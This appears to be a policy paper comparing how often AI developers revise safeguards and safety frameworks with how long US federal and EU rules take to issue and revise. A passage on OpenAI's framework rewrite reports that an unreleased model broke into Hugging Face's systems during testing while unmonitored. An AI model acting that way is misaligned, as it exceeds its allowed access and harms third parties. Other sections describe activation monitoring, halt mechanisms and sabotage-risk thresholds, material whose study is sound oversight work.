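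Filtering training data is difficult. Bengio and colleagues note that the datasets are huge and multilingual, that filters make mistakes, and that the same text can be harmful in one context and useful in another. They report that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Data filtering is also harder to revise than a classifier. Anthropic retrained its biology classifier within two months of launch, but a developer that discovers it left dangerous text in the training data may have to pretrain a new model to remove the text's influence.

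Machine unlearning is meant to avoid that expense by training a finished model to lose a specific ability. According to Bengio and colleagues, it can make models substantially safer, but current algorithms are often fragile and can damage unrelated abilities. They describe unlearning as still in development, so there is not yet any period of use in leading products to measure.

### Watching accounts and guarding the weights

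A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss misuse spread over several. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic from business customers, be stored for 30 days. It uses the records to find attacks that span several requests and harmless requests that the classifiers wrongly blocked. This involves some loss of privacy, which Anthropic tries to limit by logging each time an employee views the data and by not training new models on it.

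Anthropic's announcement included no figure for how much misuse the stored records would help detect. Bengio and colleagues say monitoring can help developers cut off malicious users, but some misuse is hard to detect, and bans can also block people doing legitimate safety research.

Developers now also vary safeguards depending on the user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes programmes through which organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, the version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability. In response, OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber work to a group of testers and added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity.

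All these controls depend on preventing theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone who stole a copy could run the model without classifiers, stored records or identity checks. OpenAI says it added further security controls in June 2025, when its models were approaching its "High" level of biological capability. Bengio and colleagues compare company safety frameworks, which list measures such as encryption and requiring several people to approve access.

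Weight security is the hardest of these safeguards to assess. A developer can count the harmless requests it blocks, but a theft of the weights may go unnoticed, and publishing details of the defences could help an attacker. Weight security has no public measure comparable to a refusal rate or hours to failure, and outsiders cannot tell when a developer replaces one control with another.

### What was replaced and what was added

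Anthropic's documented replacements mostly changed how its filters work. For example, it moved to exchange classifiers and replaced outright refusals with answers from a weaker model. It also replaced the classifiers themselves with newer versions, changing what they blocked on Fable four times in five months, after gaps of 22, 37, 25 and 69 days. An individual classifier could last longer than these gaps suggest, because the July change affected only cybersecurity and the August change only biology.

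The practice of screening requests and answers has lasted much longer. Anthropic had tested it on real traffic by January 2025 and was still using it in November 2026, so it has lasted at least 22 months. Refusal training is even older. Stored records, identity checks and probes were added to these safeguards and did not replace them.

A rule written in January 2025 that required separate classifiers for requests and answers would have been outdated within a year, but one that required developers to screen both, using any classifier they chose, would still have been current in November 2026.

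Requiring a result instead of a method would not have avoided every problem. Suppose a regulator had used Anthropic's figures in January 2026 to cap false refusals at 0.05 per cent of exchanges. Five months later, the cap could have forced the company to choose between delaying Fable 5 and releasing it with a narrower block on biology. The classifiers could have met the target on earlier models, but more false refusals were worth accepting on a more capable model.

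## How often developers rewrite their own safety frameworks

Developers also write rules for themselves in their company safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, lists periodic updating as a feature these frameworks share.

Companies face few procedural obstacles when they amend their safety frameworks, so the frameworks give a rough idea of how fast a rule could change if its writers were free to revise it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of the company's directors. The public has no formal chance to comment, and a new version can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it.

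### Version histories

The table codes each revision by its content: new technical knowledge, wider scope, clearer wording or a weaker commitment. A commitment counts as weaker if the new version lets the company do or skip something that the previous version did not, whatever the company's reason for the change.

| Version | Date | Days since previous version | Content of the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
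| **Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy** | | | |
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | New knowledge, wider scope, weaker commitments |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | Wider scope, weaker commitment |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Weaker commitment |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Wider scope, weaker commitments |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Clearer wording |
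| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | None of the four: stronger oversight |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Clearer wording or new knowledge |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Clearer wording, weaker commitment |
| **OpenAI, Preparedness Framework** | | | |
| Beta | 18 December 2023 | – | First version |
| 2 | 15 April 2025 | 484 | Wider scope, weaker commitment |
| **Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework** | | | |
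| 1 | 17 May 2024 | – | First version |
| 2 | 4 February 2025 | 263 | Wider scope |
| 3 | 22 September 2025 | 230 | Wider scope |

The median gap between Anthropic's versions is 43.5 days, but five of the nine versions date from a few months in 2026. The median rises to 64 days without versions 2.1, 2.2 and 3.1, which Anthropic described as minor, and to nearly 15 months if only the two largest revisions count. Version 2.0 came 392 days after version 1.0, and version 3.0 came 497 days after version 2.0. Version 3.4 appears to still be in force, so the current gap is already about five months.

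OpenAI has completed only one interval between versions of its framework, which lasted about 16 months. The entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies, dates the first version to December 2023. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, and in late September it was still working on the text codifying its new practices, so the second interval is at least 531 days. Google DeepMind's median interval is 246.5 days, or about eight months, for versions up to September 2025, though any later revision would change that figure.

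Five of Anthropic's eight revisions weakened at least one commitment, and only version 2.0 was clearly based on new technical knowledge. This count treats a changed footnote the same as a complete rewrite, and some of the classifications are debatable. For example, version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern", which could mean that Anthropic had learned something about the threat or had drafted the threshold badly. Even so, frequent revision is weak evidence on its own that a framework is keeping up with the science.

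### Named methods that went out of date

The best evidence for defenders of self-governance is version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy. The first version required the company's researchers to use 1 per cent of the computing power that had trained a model to draw out its abilities, and to keep a sixfold safety buffer between the models they tested and a dangerous level of capability. Thirteen months later, in version 2.0, Anthropic replaced both rules with general requirements because it had found that "specific methodologies may become outdated when new research developments are introduced".

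The first version also required Anthropic to specify its tests in advance. Version 2.0 instead required the company to make a case, using the best evidence available at the time, that a model was well short of each dangerous threshold. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy described what amounts to a small case of technical lock-in. The policy named placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously. The researchers switched to tasks they considered better without first amending the policy, although on one reading it required them to. In another area, their tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and Anthropic conceded that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques.

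Anthropic could depart from its own policy, disclose this later and amend the text. A developer bound by a regulator's rule might have had to keep running the old tasks until the regulator agreed to change them. The episode supports the defenders' claim that companies can correct their own rules quickly. It also supports part of the case against prescriptive regulation, since a policy that named methods went out of date in about a year even though the people developing those methods wrote it.

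Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a broader argument for voluntary measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that when one company adopts a responsible practice, others copy it, partly because they lose recruits to the company that has it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". On this view, a framework sets an example for other companies as well as constraining the company that wrote it.

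### Commitments that changed as they began to bind

Critics see the same history as a series of retreats, in which companies relax their promises when keeping them becomes burdensome. The timing of each change, as well as the reason Anthropic gave for it, can help test this view.

Anthropic's first policy required a full round of evaluations every three months. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months, but only after the company had finished one round three days late. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often rather than well. The same version also changed what happened when a model reached the threshold for being able to copy itself and survive without human help. This would now lead to more testing and faster preparation instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards, which Anthropic had concluded were unnecessary for models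 at that level.

The timing of version 2.2 favours the critics more. Anthropic groups its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the third, ASL-3, includes protection against theft of a model's weights. The policy already did not require this protection to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 for the first time.

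Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level was many people getting past the safeguards on a public model, and that a few employees who could steal the weights would add little to that danger. This may well be right, but the argument didn't depend on any new result, and the company could have made it when it revised the standard the previous October.

Version 3.0, published in 2026, made the largest change. The executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried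 on, the least careful would set the pace, but acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy, a threshold in the old version was close to taking effect. Two weeks earlier, the company had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had already begun writing reports on sabotage risk without waiting for the threshold, so it was not trying to avoid that work.

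The rewrite also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining the dangers its models pose and why it thinks the benefits justify them. If a report on a model that has crossed the research threshold leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see a fuller version and comment publicly. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request such a review at other times and approve the choice of reviewer. Version 3.4, however, guaranteed at least 200 employees access to the unredacted reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance.

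GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from a research organisation that studies AI governance, partly supports each side. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than a promise Anthropic would not keep, and welcomes the new reports, though they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. It also warns that competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without doing enough to compensate, which could reverse Amodei's race.

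Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, had already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

### A threshold reworded before Anthropic met it

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for automated AI research twice since version 3.0. The original text referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. Version 3.1 specified the first meaning. The two differ because doubling the number of researchers, or their output, does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

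In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but other obstacles slowed research enough to keep the overall rate constant. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to detect AI progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating. The change narrowed the conditions for crossing the threshold, although the company presented it as a better definition of a concept that had "proven difficult to operationalize".

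If the aim was never to reach the threshold, it failed within about four months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold by itself.

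The wording of the threshold turned out to matter less than the consequences of crossing it, which Anthropic had changed in February. The policy recommends that every frontier developer protect the weights of AI this capable against even the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic promises ambitious security research and extensive internal monitoring, but it promises to meet that standard only if certain conditions about its competitors apply.

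A company may still act cautiously after weakening its written commitments. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Version 3.1 of its policy had made explicit that the company could pause even when the policy did not require it, and the same discretion lets Anthropic decide when to resume.

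### OpenAI's rewrite and its safety cases

OpenAI tightened its safeguards when its strictest threshold began to apply, but was slower to update its written framework. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had reached that level.

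OpenAI announced the rewrite between those dates. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the tighter safeguards to the evidence about Astra and to an incident involving another unreleased model and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the model broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do.

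According to Constantin, OpenAI acknowledged that most of its framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI could amend the framework at any time, but it kept much of the text for 32 months, through several generations of models, and announced a full rewrite only after a serious incident.

OpenAI's practices changed much faster than the text of its safety framework. OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra with tools on 7 August, the day it disclosed the possible Critical rating. The system examines the model's internal activations at every token and is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. It adds about 20 per cent to computing costs, and OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The company also paused about two weeks of training.

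OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, as already used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. The company treated a full safety case as an aspiration because each new level of AI capability can bring unanticipated behaviour.

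By November, OpenAI had turned part of this into a requirement. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safety cases and a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A count of numbered framework versions would miss these substantial changes to OpenAI's self-governance.

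A company's practice can also weaken while the text of its framework stays the same. The first Preparedness Framework set up a dedicated team to assess catastrophic risks. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained. Outsiders cannot settle such a dispute by comparing versions of the framework.

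### Why the frameworks now name fewer methods

Even companies that can amend their rules within weeks have moved away from naming specific safety methods. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed specific controls for future capability levels. Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" and asks for a strong argument that the risk is under control. A safety case also lets a developer change its methods as long as it can still support its argument.

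Anthropic's policy still mentions some safeguards. It requires filters for chemical and biological weapons that are at least as robust as the company's first Constitutional Classifiers. This sets a minimum performance standard but doesn't require the original design, so Anthropic could replace its separate request and answer filters with exchange classifiers and probes without amending the policy.

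Anthropic has moved its more specific plans to a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it can update without issuing a new version of the policy. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match all the participants in its bug bounty combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system. Anthropic calls these goals public targets rather than "hard commitments", so if it misses one, outsiders can only criticise it.

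Anthropic acknowledges that flexible wording means developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument for safety. It suggests that third parties should eventually judge these arguments, possibly under national regulation. Until then, the developer that writes the argument usually also decides whether it is good enough.

Both companies also keep their voluntary frameworks separate from the documents they write to comply with the law. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for its duties in California and the European Union, but it still bases its internal practice on the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy. The intervals in the table therefore show how fast companies revise promises they can change at will. Companies may revise the legally required documents at a different pace.

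## How long US federal rules take to issue and revise

A US federal agency usually has to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before it can issue a binding rule, and it has to repeat much of this work to change the rule later. A company can amend its own safety framework without this process. Estimates of how long a new rule takes range from about 13 months to more than four years, mainly because researchers measure from different starting points and include different kinds of rules.

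### From first idea to court challenge

*Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the stages of rulemaking. A rule may start with an instruction from Congress, a petition from outside the agency or an idea from the agency's own staff. Officials gather information, compare options and write a concept paper. The rulemaking generally begins once managers approve this paper, but some staff may already have worked on the subject for years. For example, two of the EPA's drinking-water rules drew on an expert panel that had met years before the agency proposed them.

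Lawyers, economists and technical specialists then draft the rule and a preamble that explains it. They also write the analyses that other laws require, such as small-business studies under the Regulatory Flexibility Act. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, agencies need approval from the White House budget office before imposing new reporting requirements on the public.

Important drafts also go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the budget office. A rule that affects the economy by $100 million or more a year counts as "economically significant" and needs OIRA's review, unless it comes from an independent commission such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). "Major" rules are nearly the same category under a different law. In 2009, OIRA generally had 90 days to finish a review. Of the 12 reviewed rules that GAO examined, ten changed as a result.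 In a rule on dietary supplements, for example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cut how long companies had to keep reserve samples from three years to two.

OIRA's formal review takes up little of the time needed to issue a rule, although some critics blame OIRA for much of the delay. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking*, a post on an environmental law blog, combined two sets of data for five years between 2002 and 2012. The review took between 3 and 9 per cent of the time needed for an economically significant rule, averaging 5.8 per cent. For a rule that takes two and a half years, the average amounts to about 53 days. These figures exclude informal discussions with OIRA and the time agencies spend preparing for its questions.

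After the review, the agency publishes the proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and takes comments. If staff rewrite the rule in response, they may have to redo some of their analysis. A significant rule then returns to OIRA before the agency publishes the final version and its effective date.

After an agency issues a rule, opponents can ask it to reconsider or can sue it. *Ossification's Demise?* (Johnson, 2008) found that lawsuits challenged 75 per cent of the economically significant rules the EPA issued between 2001 and 2005. A defeat in court seldom ends a rule permanently. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) describes a study by William Jordan of 61 cases from 1985 to 1995 in which a federal appeals court sent a rule back to the agency. In all but five, the agency recovered at least part of its original policy, often fairly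 quickly and by explaining the rule better.

Agencies can also delay a rule after they publish it. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) postponed part of its formaldehyde standard eight times over three years. Most studies of rulemaking measure only the time until the final rule is published, so they can understate the adoption lag, which runs until the obligations apply.

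An agency may issue a rule without a proposal and comments if it has "good cause", for example in an emergency or when a change is too minor to interest the public. Wagner and colleagues cite a later GAO count in which only about 65 per cent of major rules issued from 2003 to 2010 had gone through both steps.

### Where the clock starts

GAO picked 16 rules at random from the major and other significant rules that eight offices had completed between January 2006 and May 2008. The rules took just over four years on average from the start of work to the final rule, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The average was just over one year for the SEC's four rules, just over three years for the Department of Transportation's, five and a half years for the EPA's and seven years for the FDA's.

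The average covers only 16 rules, so one slow case raises it a lot. An FDA rule on drug labels for doctors took 13 years, and without it the average would fall to about three and a half years. GAO warns that neither the agencies nor the rules are representative. It also found that a rule's size did not explain most of the variation in how long rules took, since some non-major rules took as long as major ones or longer. Rules also took longer when priorities changed and staff set them aside for work that Congress or their managers wanted first.

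For most of the 16 rules, preparing the proposal took at least as long as everything after it. The stage from proposal to final rule lasted between half a year and nearly five years. A study that measures from the proposal will therefore often leave out at least half of the total time.

Larger studies often measure from when a rule first appears in the Unified Agenda, a list of planned rules that the government publishes twice a year. Legal Planet reports that Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, measured this way and found that economically significant rules took about 2.5 years on average. The average was more than four years when the agency had published an advance notice asking for views before it wrote a proposal. Legal Planet points out that the extra notice may have slowed these rules, or agencies may use it for the hardest ones.

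An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, measures from the same starting point but gives a much lower figure, a median of 401 days (about 1.1 years) for 361 major rules issued between 2005 and 2014. Part of the gap arises because the earlier figure is an average, which very slow rules raise much more than they raise a median. In the Cato data, 167 rules took less than a year, but 34 took between five and ten years and six took longer.

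If the rules that took less than a year averaged six months, the 34 slow ones seven years, the six slowest 12 years and the remaining 154 two years, the average for all 361 would be about 1.9 years. On these assumptions, the choice between average and median accounts for more than half of the difference between Cato's figure and Public Citizen's.

The mix of rules also lowered Cato's median. Agencies issued 22 of the 361 rules without a proposal and before listing them. Leaving these out raises the median to 440 days. The period also included 61 major rules that the Obama administration completed between the end of 2010 and the end of 2012 under the Affordable Care Act, which reformed health insurance, and the Dodd–Frank Act, which reformed financial regulation. Over the whole decade, OSHA finished four major rules, which took ten years on average.

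The Cato article concludes that officials can move quickly when they want to and that they face too few obstacles. The data support the first claim well. The second depends on how good the resulting rules are, and counting the days a rule takes does not measure its quality.

The effect of the starting point is easier to see when comparing estimates for a single agency. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce 2012) cites an earlier study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants. That study, by Wendy Wagner and others, separately recorded the time before and after each rule was proposed.

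| EPA rules counted | Clock starts | Time to final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Four significant rules (GAO) | Agency begins work | 5.5 years on average |
| 90 rules on toxic air pollutants (cited by Pierce) | Agency begins work | 5.5 years on average |
| Economically significant rules (Public Citizen) | First listing in the agenda | Almost 4 years on average |
| Major rules from the air office (Cato Institute) | First listing in the agenda | Typically 2.5 years |
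| The same 90 rules on toxic air pollutants | Publication of the proposal | 1.5 years on average |

Johnson found that the EPA generally finished the rules it issued between 2001 and 2005 within 1.5 to 2 years. This is close to the time in the last row of the table, so the two results agree if Johnson measured from the proposal. If he measured from an earlier point, the EPA was much quicker with its rules in general than with those on toxic air pollutants. Johnson also found that rules with the heaviest procedural requirements did not take much longer than others. But he cautions that the EPA might look fast because it had stopped attempting the most contentious rules.

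All these estimates also count only finished rules, which biases them downwards, just as leaving out safety methods still in use biases estimates of how long methods last. GAO's rules date from 2006 to 2008 and Cato's from 2005 to 2014, so the figures are better evidence of how times vary between agencies than of how long a rule would take in 2026.

### The dispute over ossification

McGarity's claim of procedural ossification became widely accepted among lawyers, mostly because of case studies. To test it more broadly, Yackee and Yackee identified 2,718 final rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990 and matched them to their proposals. The department regulates hunting, grazing, national parks, mining and endangered species, among other things. Its main agencies existed throughout the period, so the study could compare rules from before and after the mid-1970s,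 when ossification had supposedly set in. The EPA's rules would not have allowed this comparison because the agency was only created in 1970.

Kaplan–Meier estimates show that about 80 per cent of the rules proposed up to 1975 were final within 200 days of the proposal, and 90 per cent within a year. For later proposals, about 40 per cent were final within 200 days and 65 per cent within a year, and it took roughly two years for 90 per cent to become final.

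Yackee and Yackee call this marked slowdown their strongest evidence of a change in rulemaking, but they doubt that it amounts to ossification. McGarity had written that the Federal Trade Commission's early rules took one to two years after the proposal, and that an average rule in the ossified period might take five years. By that standard, most of Interior's rules were still quick, and only 17, or less than 1 per cent, took five years or more.

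The department also published more proposals, averaging 72 a year from 1955 to 1975 and 111 a year from 1976 to 1990. The share that became final rules hardly changed, going from 89 to 88 per cent.

Some of the extra time went into better explanations. The average final rule from the National Park Service, one of Interior's agencies, grew from 849 words to 4,014. In 1959, the service responded to public comments on one rule by saying that it had considered everything relevant. In 1986, it wrote almost 6,000 words responding to comments on a rule about signs and structures in a single park in Washington.

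Some of the delay also came from within the Interior Department. Officials told Yackee and Yackee in 2010 that drafts could sit for months or years with the department's own lawyers, who gave priority to court cases. Congress could repeal several procedural laws without shortening that wait.

Pierce, a law professor and one of the main proponents of the ossification thesis, made two central objections. The first is that Yackee and Yackee's measure leaves out the years agencies spend on a proposal before publishing it. Courts reject a final rule if the proposal did not adequately foreshadow it, so an agency has to do most of its work before publishing the proposal. In the study of 90 EPA rules, this earlier stage took four of the five and a half years. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge the omission and add that agencies may have moved more of their work into this stage over time, which would mean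 the slowdown was worse than they measured.

Pierce then uses the EPA figures to estimate how long Interior's rules took in total, including the missing years before the proposal. EPA rules took 5.5 years in total, 1.5 of them after the proposal. At the same ratio, two years after the proposal at Interior would mean about 7.3 years in total (2 × 5.5 ÷ 1.5). He concludes that most of Interior's rules took six to eight years.

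This estimate is much weaker than the objection behind it. About 90 per cent of Interior's later proposals had become final within two years, so two years describes slow rules, not typical ones. The median was between 200 days and a year, which gives a total of about 2.0 to 3.7 years even with Pierce's ratio. That ratio comes from highly technical pollution standards, and there is no evidence that a rule on hunting or camping needs the same preparation.

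His other main objection is that Yackee and Yackee studied the wrong rules. He argues that ossification affects only high-stakes rules, the hundred or so economically significant ones the government issues each year, and he agrees that agencies can deal with routine matters quickly. He also admits that he and others had described the problem too broadly.

Interior Department data show that the Fish and Wildlife Service finished fewer than 60 per cent of its endangered species rules within a year of proposing them, compared with almost all of its other rules. Endangered species rules often involve complex science and political conflict. However, economic significance alone is a poor guide to delay. Nearly half of the 361 major rules in Cato's data took less than a year from their first listing. An earlier study by Yackee and Yackee, covering 1983 to 2006, found that economically significant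 proposals were no more likely to be delayed than others. It too left out the drafting stage.

Pierce also disputes the choice of 1975 as a dividing line. Courts had already made rulemaking burdensome by then, he argues, and Supreme Court decisions in 1973 and 1978 removed some of the burden. He would prefer a comparison with the years before 1906, when Congress first imposed both compulsory procedures and court review on an agency. In the 1850s, a federal board subject to neither reduced steamboat explosions by 80 per cent within five years. That example does not explain why Interior's rules slowed down after the mid-1970s. Pierce calls the slowdown relatively small, although the share of rules finished within 200 days had halved.

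Yackee and Yackee's evidence shows that not all federal rulemaking has stalled. Pierce is right that the full process takes much longer than their figures suggest, and that some technical, contested rules take many years. Neither side established how much of the delay comes from legal procedures and how much from difficult science, politics or staff shortages.

A rule that told AI developers how to test or safeguard their models would probably be more like the EPA's pollution standards than Interior's routine rules, because it would be technical and companies with a lot of money at stake would contest it. Based on the EPA and GAO averages, a reasonable estimate is four to six years from the start of work to a final rule. An administration that made the rule a priority could probably finish in one to two and a half years, as the Obama administration did with many of its health and finance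 rules.

### How often agencies revise their rules

*Dynamic Rulemaking*, by Wagner, McGarity and colleagues, found that agencies often revise finished rules. The researchers traced rules in four programmes at three agencies back to the mid-1970s and looked for every later change. McGarity had earlier warned that agencies have reason to leave finished rules alone.

| Programme | Original rules | Revised at least once |
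|---|---|---|
| EPA, toxic air pollutants | 81 | 67 (83%) |
| EPA, chemical testing | 21 | 21 (100%) |
| OSHA, workplace health and safety | 40 | 22 (55%) |
| Federal Communications Commission, broadcasting | 41 | 23 (56%) |
| Total | 183 | 133 (73%) |

The agencies made 462 revisions, or about 2.5 for every original rule. This may understate how often they revised rules, since some of the rules that the study treats as originals were themselves revisions of older ones. But Wagner and colleagues chose the four programmes deliberately, so the 73 per cent figure may not apply to federal rules in general.

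Many of the revisions were minor, though the exact share is unclear. A breakdown by type lists 109 "corrections", a little under a quarter of the total. Only about a third of all revisions went through notice and comment, the usual procedure for a substantial change. If every correction was minor and every revision with a comment period was substantial, then between about a quarter and two-thirds of the revisions were minor.

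Even that range depends on the agencies' own labels, which can mislead. One OSHA correction changed "of" to "or" in a table heading. Another changed "should" to "shall" in a safety standard for concrete construction, which turned a recommendation into a legal duty. The EPA once exempted a group of businesses from a permit requirement for cleaning machines without first asking for comments.

The EPA changed 88 of its 102 rules, often through small technical amendments. OSHA changed only 22 of its 40, but some of its revisions were far larger than the original rule. In the most extreme case, it made 189 changes to one rule and published 361 pages of revisions. Wagner and colleagues suggest that deadlines explain part of the difference between the agencies. The EPA had to issue its original rules by court-enforceable deadlines, so it may have made more mistakes that needed fixing.

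OSHA's record is the more worrying one for anyone who wants rules to keep up with technology. Over several decades, the agency made around 90 revisions for a set of 40 rules, but only about 30 were substantial enough for a notice-and-comment period. It left 18 of the 40 rules unchanged throughout.

The EPA's chemical-testing rules are closer to a rule on AI evaluations because they tell manufacturers which tests to run on a chemical and how to run them, down to the length of exposure and the gas flow rate. All 21 rules changed at least once. Typically, a manufacturer asked for a different procedure, the EPA agreed by letter, and it later published the new wording in an annual batch. In one amendment, the EPA approved a single six-hour exposure with three sampling times for a test on mice.

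A rule can therefore name a method in detail and still allow parts of it to change easily. The EPA could adjust a procedure without starting a new rulemaking because the law exempts minor changes from notice and comment. A regulator of AI might use the same exemption to raise the token limit in a required cyber test. Replacing question sets with simulated networks would be harder, because it would change what developers have to do and would normally require a new proposal.

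The EPA's flexibility also had drawbacks. Its published amendments often gave only the new wording, not what it replaced or why, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a test had become weaker. The agency revised one rule, on a group of fluorine compounds, five times in six years without inviting comments. Each change looked small, but Wagner and colleagues judged the combined effect to be significant. About three-quarters of the revisions to the testing rules gave companies more time to comply, usually about a year. Repeated extensions sometimes added up to five or six years.

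In these programmes, requests from regulated companies were among the most common reasons for a revision. This is evidence against one part of the lock-in argument, Dickinson and Frazier's expectation that companies will defend a rule once they have adapted to it. AI developers would also have the money and expertise to press for changes if a rule kept them from using a better method. They would have less reason to complain about an outdated test that was easy to pass, and the people such a test fails to protect are usually less organised.

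Compulsory reviews, which Marchant and others recommend to fix outdated rules, had little visible effect. Since 1980, the Regulatory Flexibility Act has required agencies to conduct ten-yearly reviews of rules that heavily burden small organisations, and presidents from Jimmy Carter onwards have ordered wider reviews. Yet more than 99 per cent of the revisions appear to have had other causes, such as petitions, court decisions, accidents or problems that inspectors noticed.

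Congress can also write a timetable into the law governing a particular programme. It requires annual catch limits for some fisheries, and a review of the standards for toxic air pollutants at least every eight years. These reviews produced a minority of the EPA's revisions. Agencies do not always meet these deadlines. Pierce cites a 1985 study that found the EPA had met 17 per cent of 328 deadlines for rules under the Clean Air Act.

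## How long AI rules have taken so far

There are few AI-specific rules, and several do not apply yet. The time from a first formal step, such as a published proposal, to when companies must comply ranges from eight months to more than seven years, counting dates legislators have set for 2027 and 2028.

The table rounds each interval to the nearest month. Officials usually start work before the first formal step, so adoption takes longer than the table shows. For example, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a white paper on AI in February 2020, 14 months before it proposed the AI Act.

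| Instrument | First formal step | Adopted | Applies from | Months from first step to application | First revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, first bans | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 February 2025 | 45 | July 2026: two bans added |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 51 | None to the duties |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | 79 (originally 63) | July 2026: postponed |
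| EU AI Act, high-risk systems in regulated products | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | 87 (originally 75) | July 2026: postponed |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | 30 September 2024 | 10 July 2025 | 2 August 2025 | 10 | No sign of one by October 2026 |
| EN 18286, first harmonised standard for the AI Act | 22 May 2023 | 12 July 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 41 | None yet |
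| EU Digital Omnibus on AI | 19 November 2025 | 8 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 8 | None |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Not public | 30 October 2023 | Reporting due within 90 days | – | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
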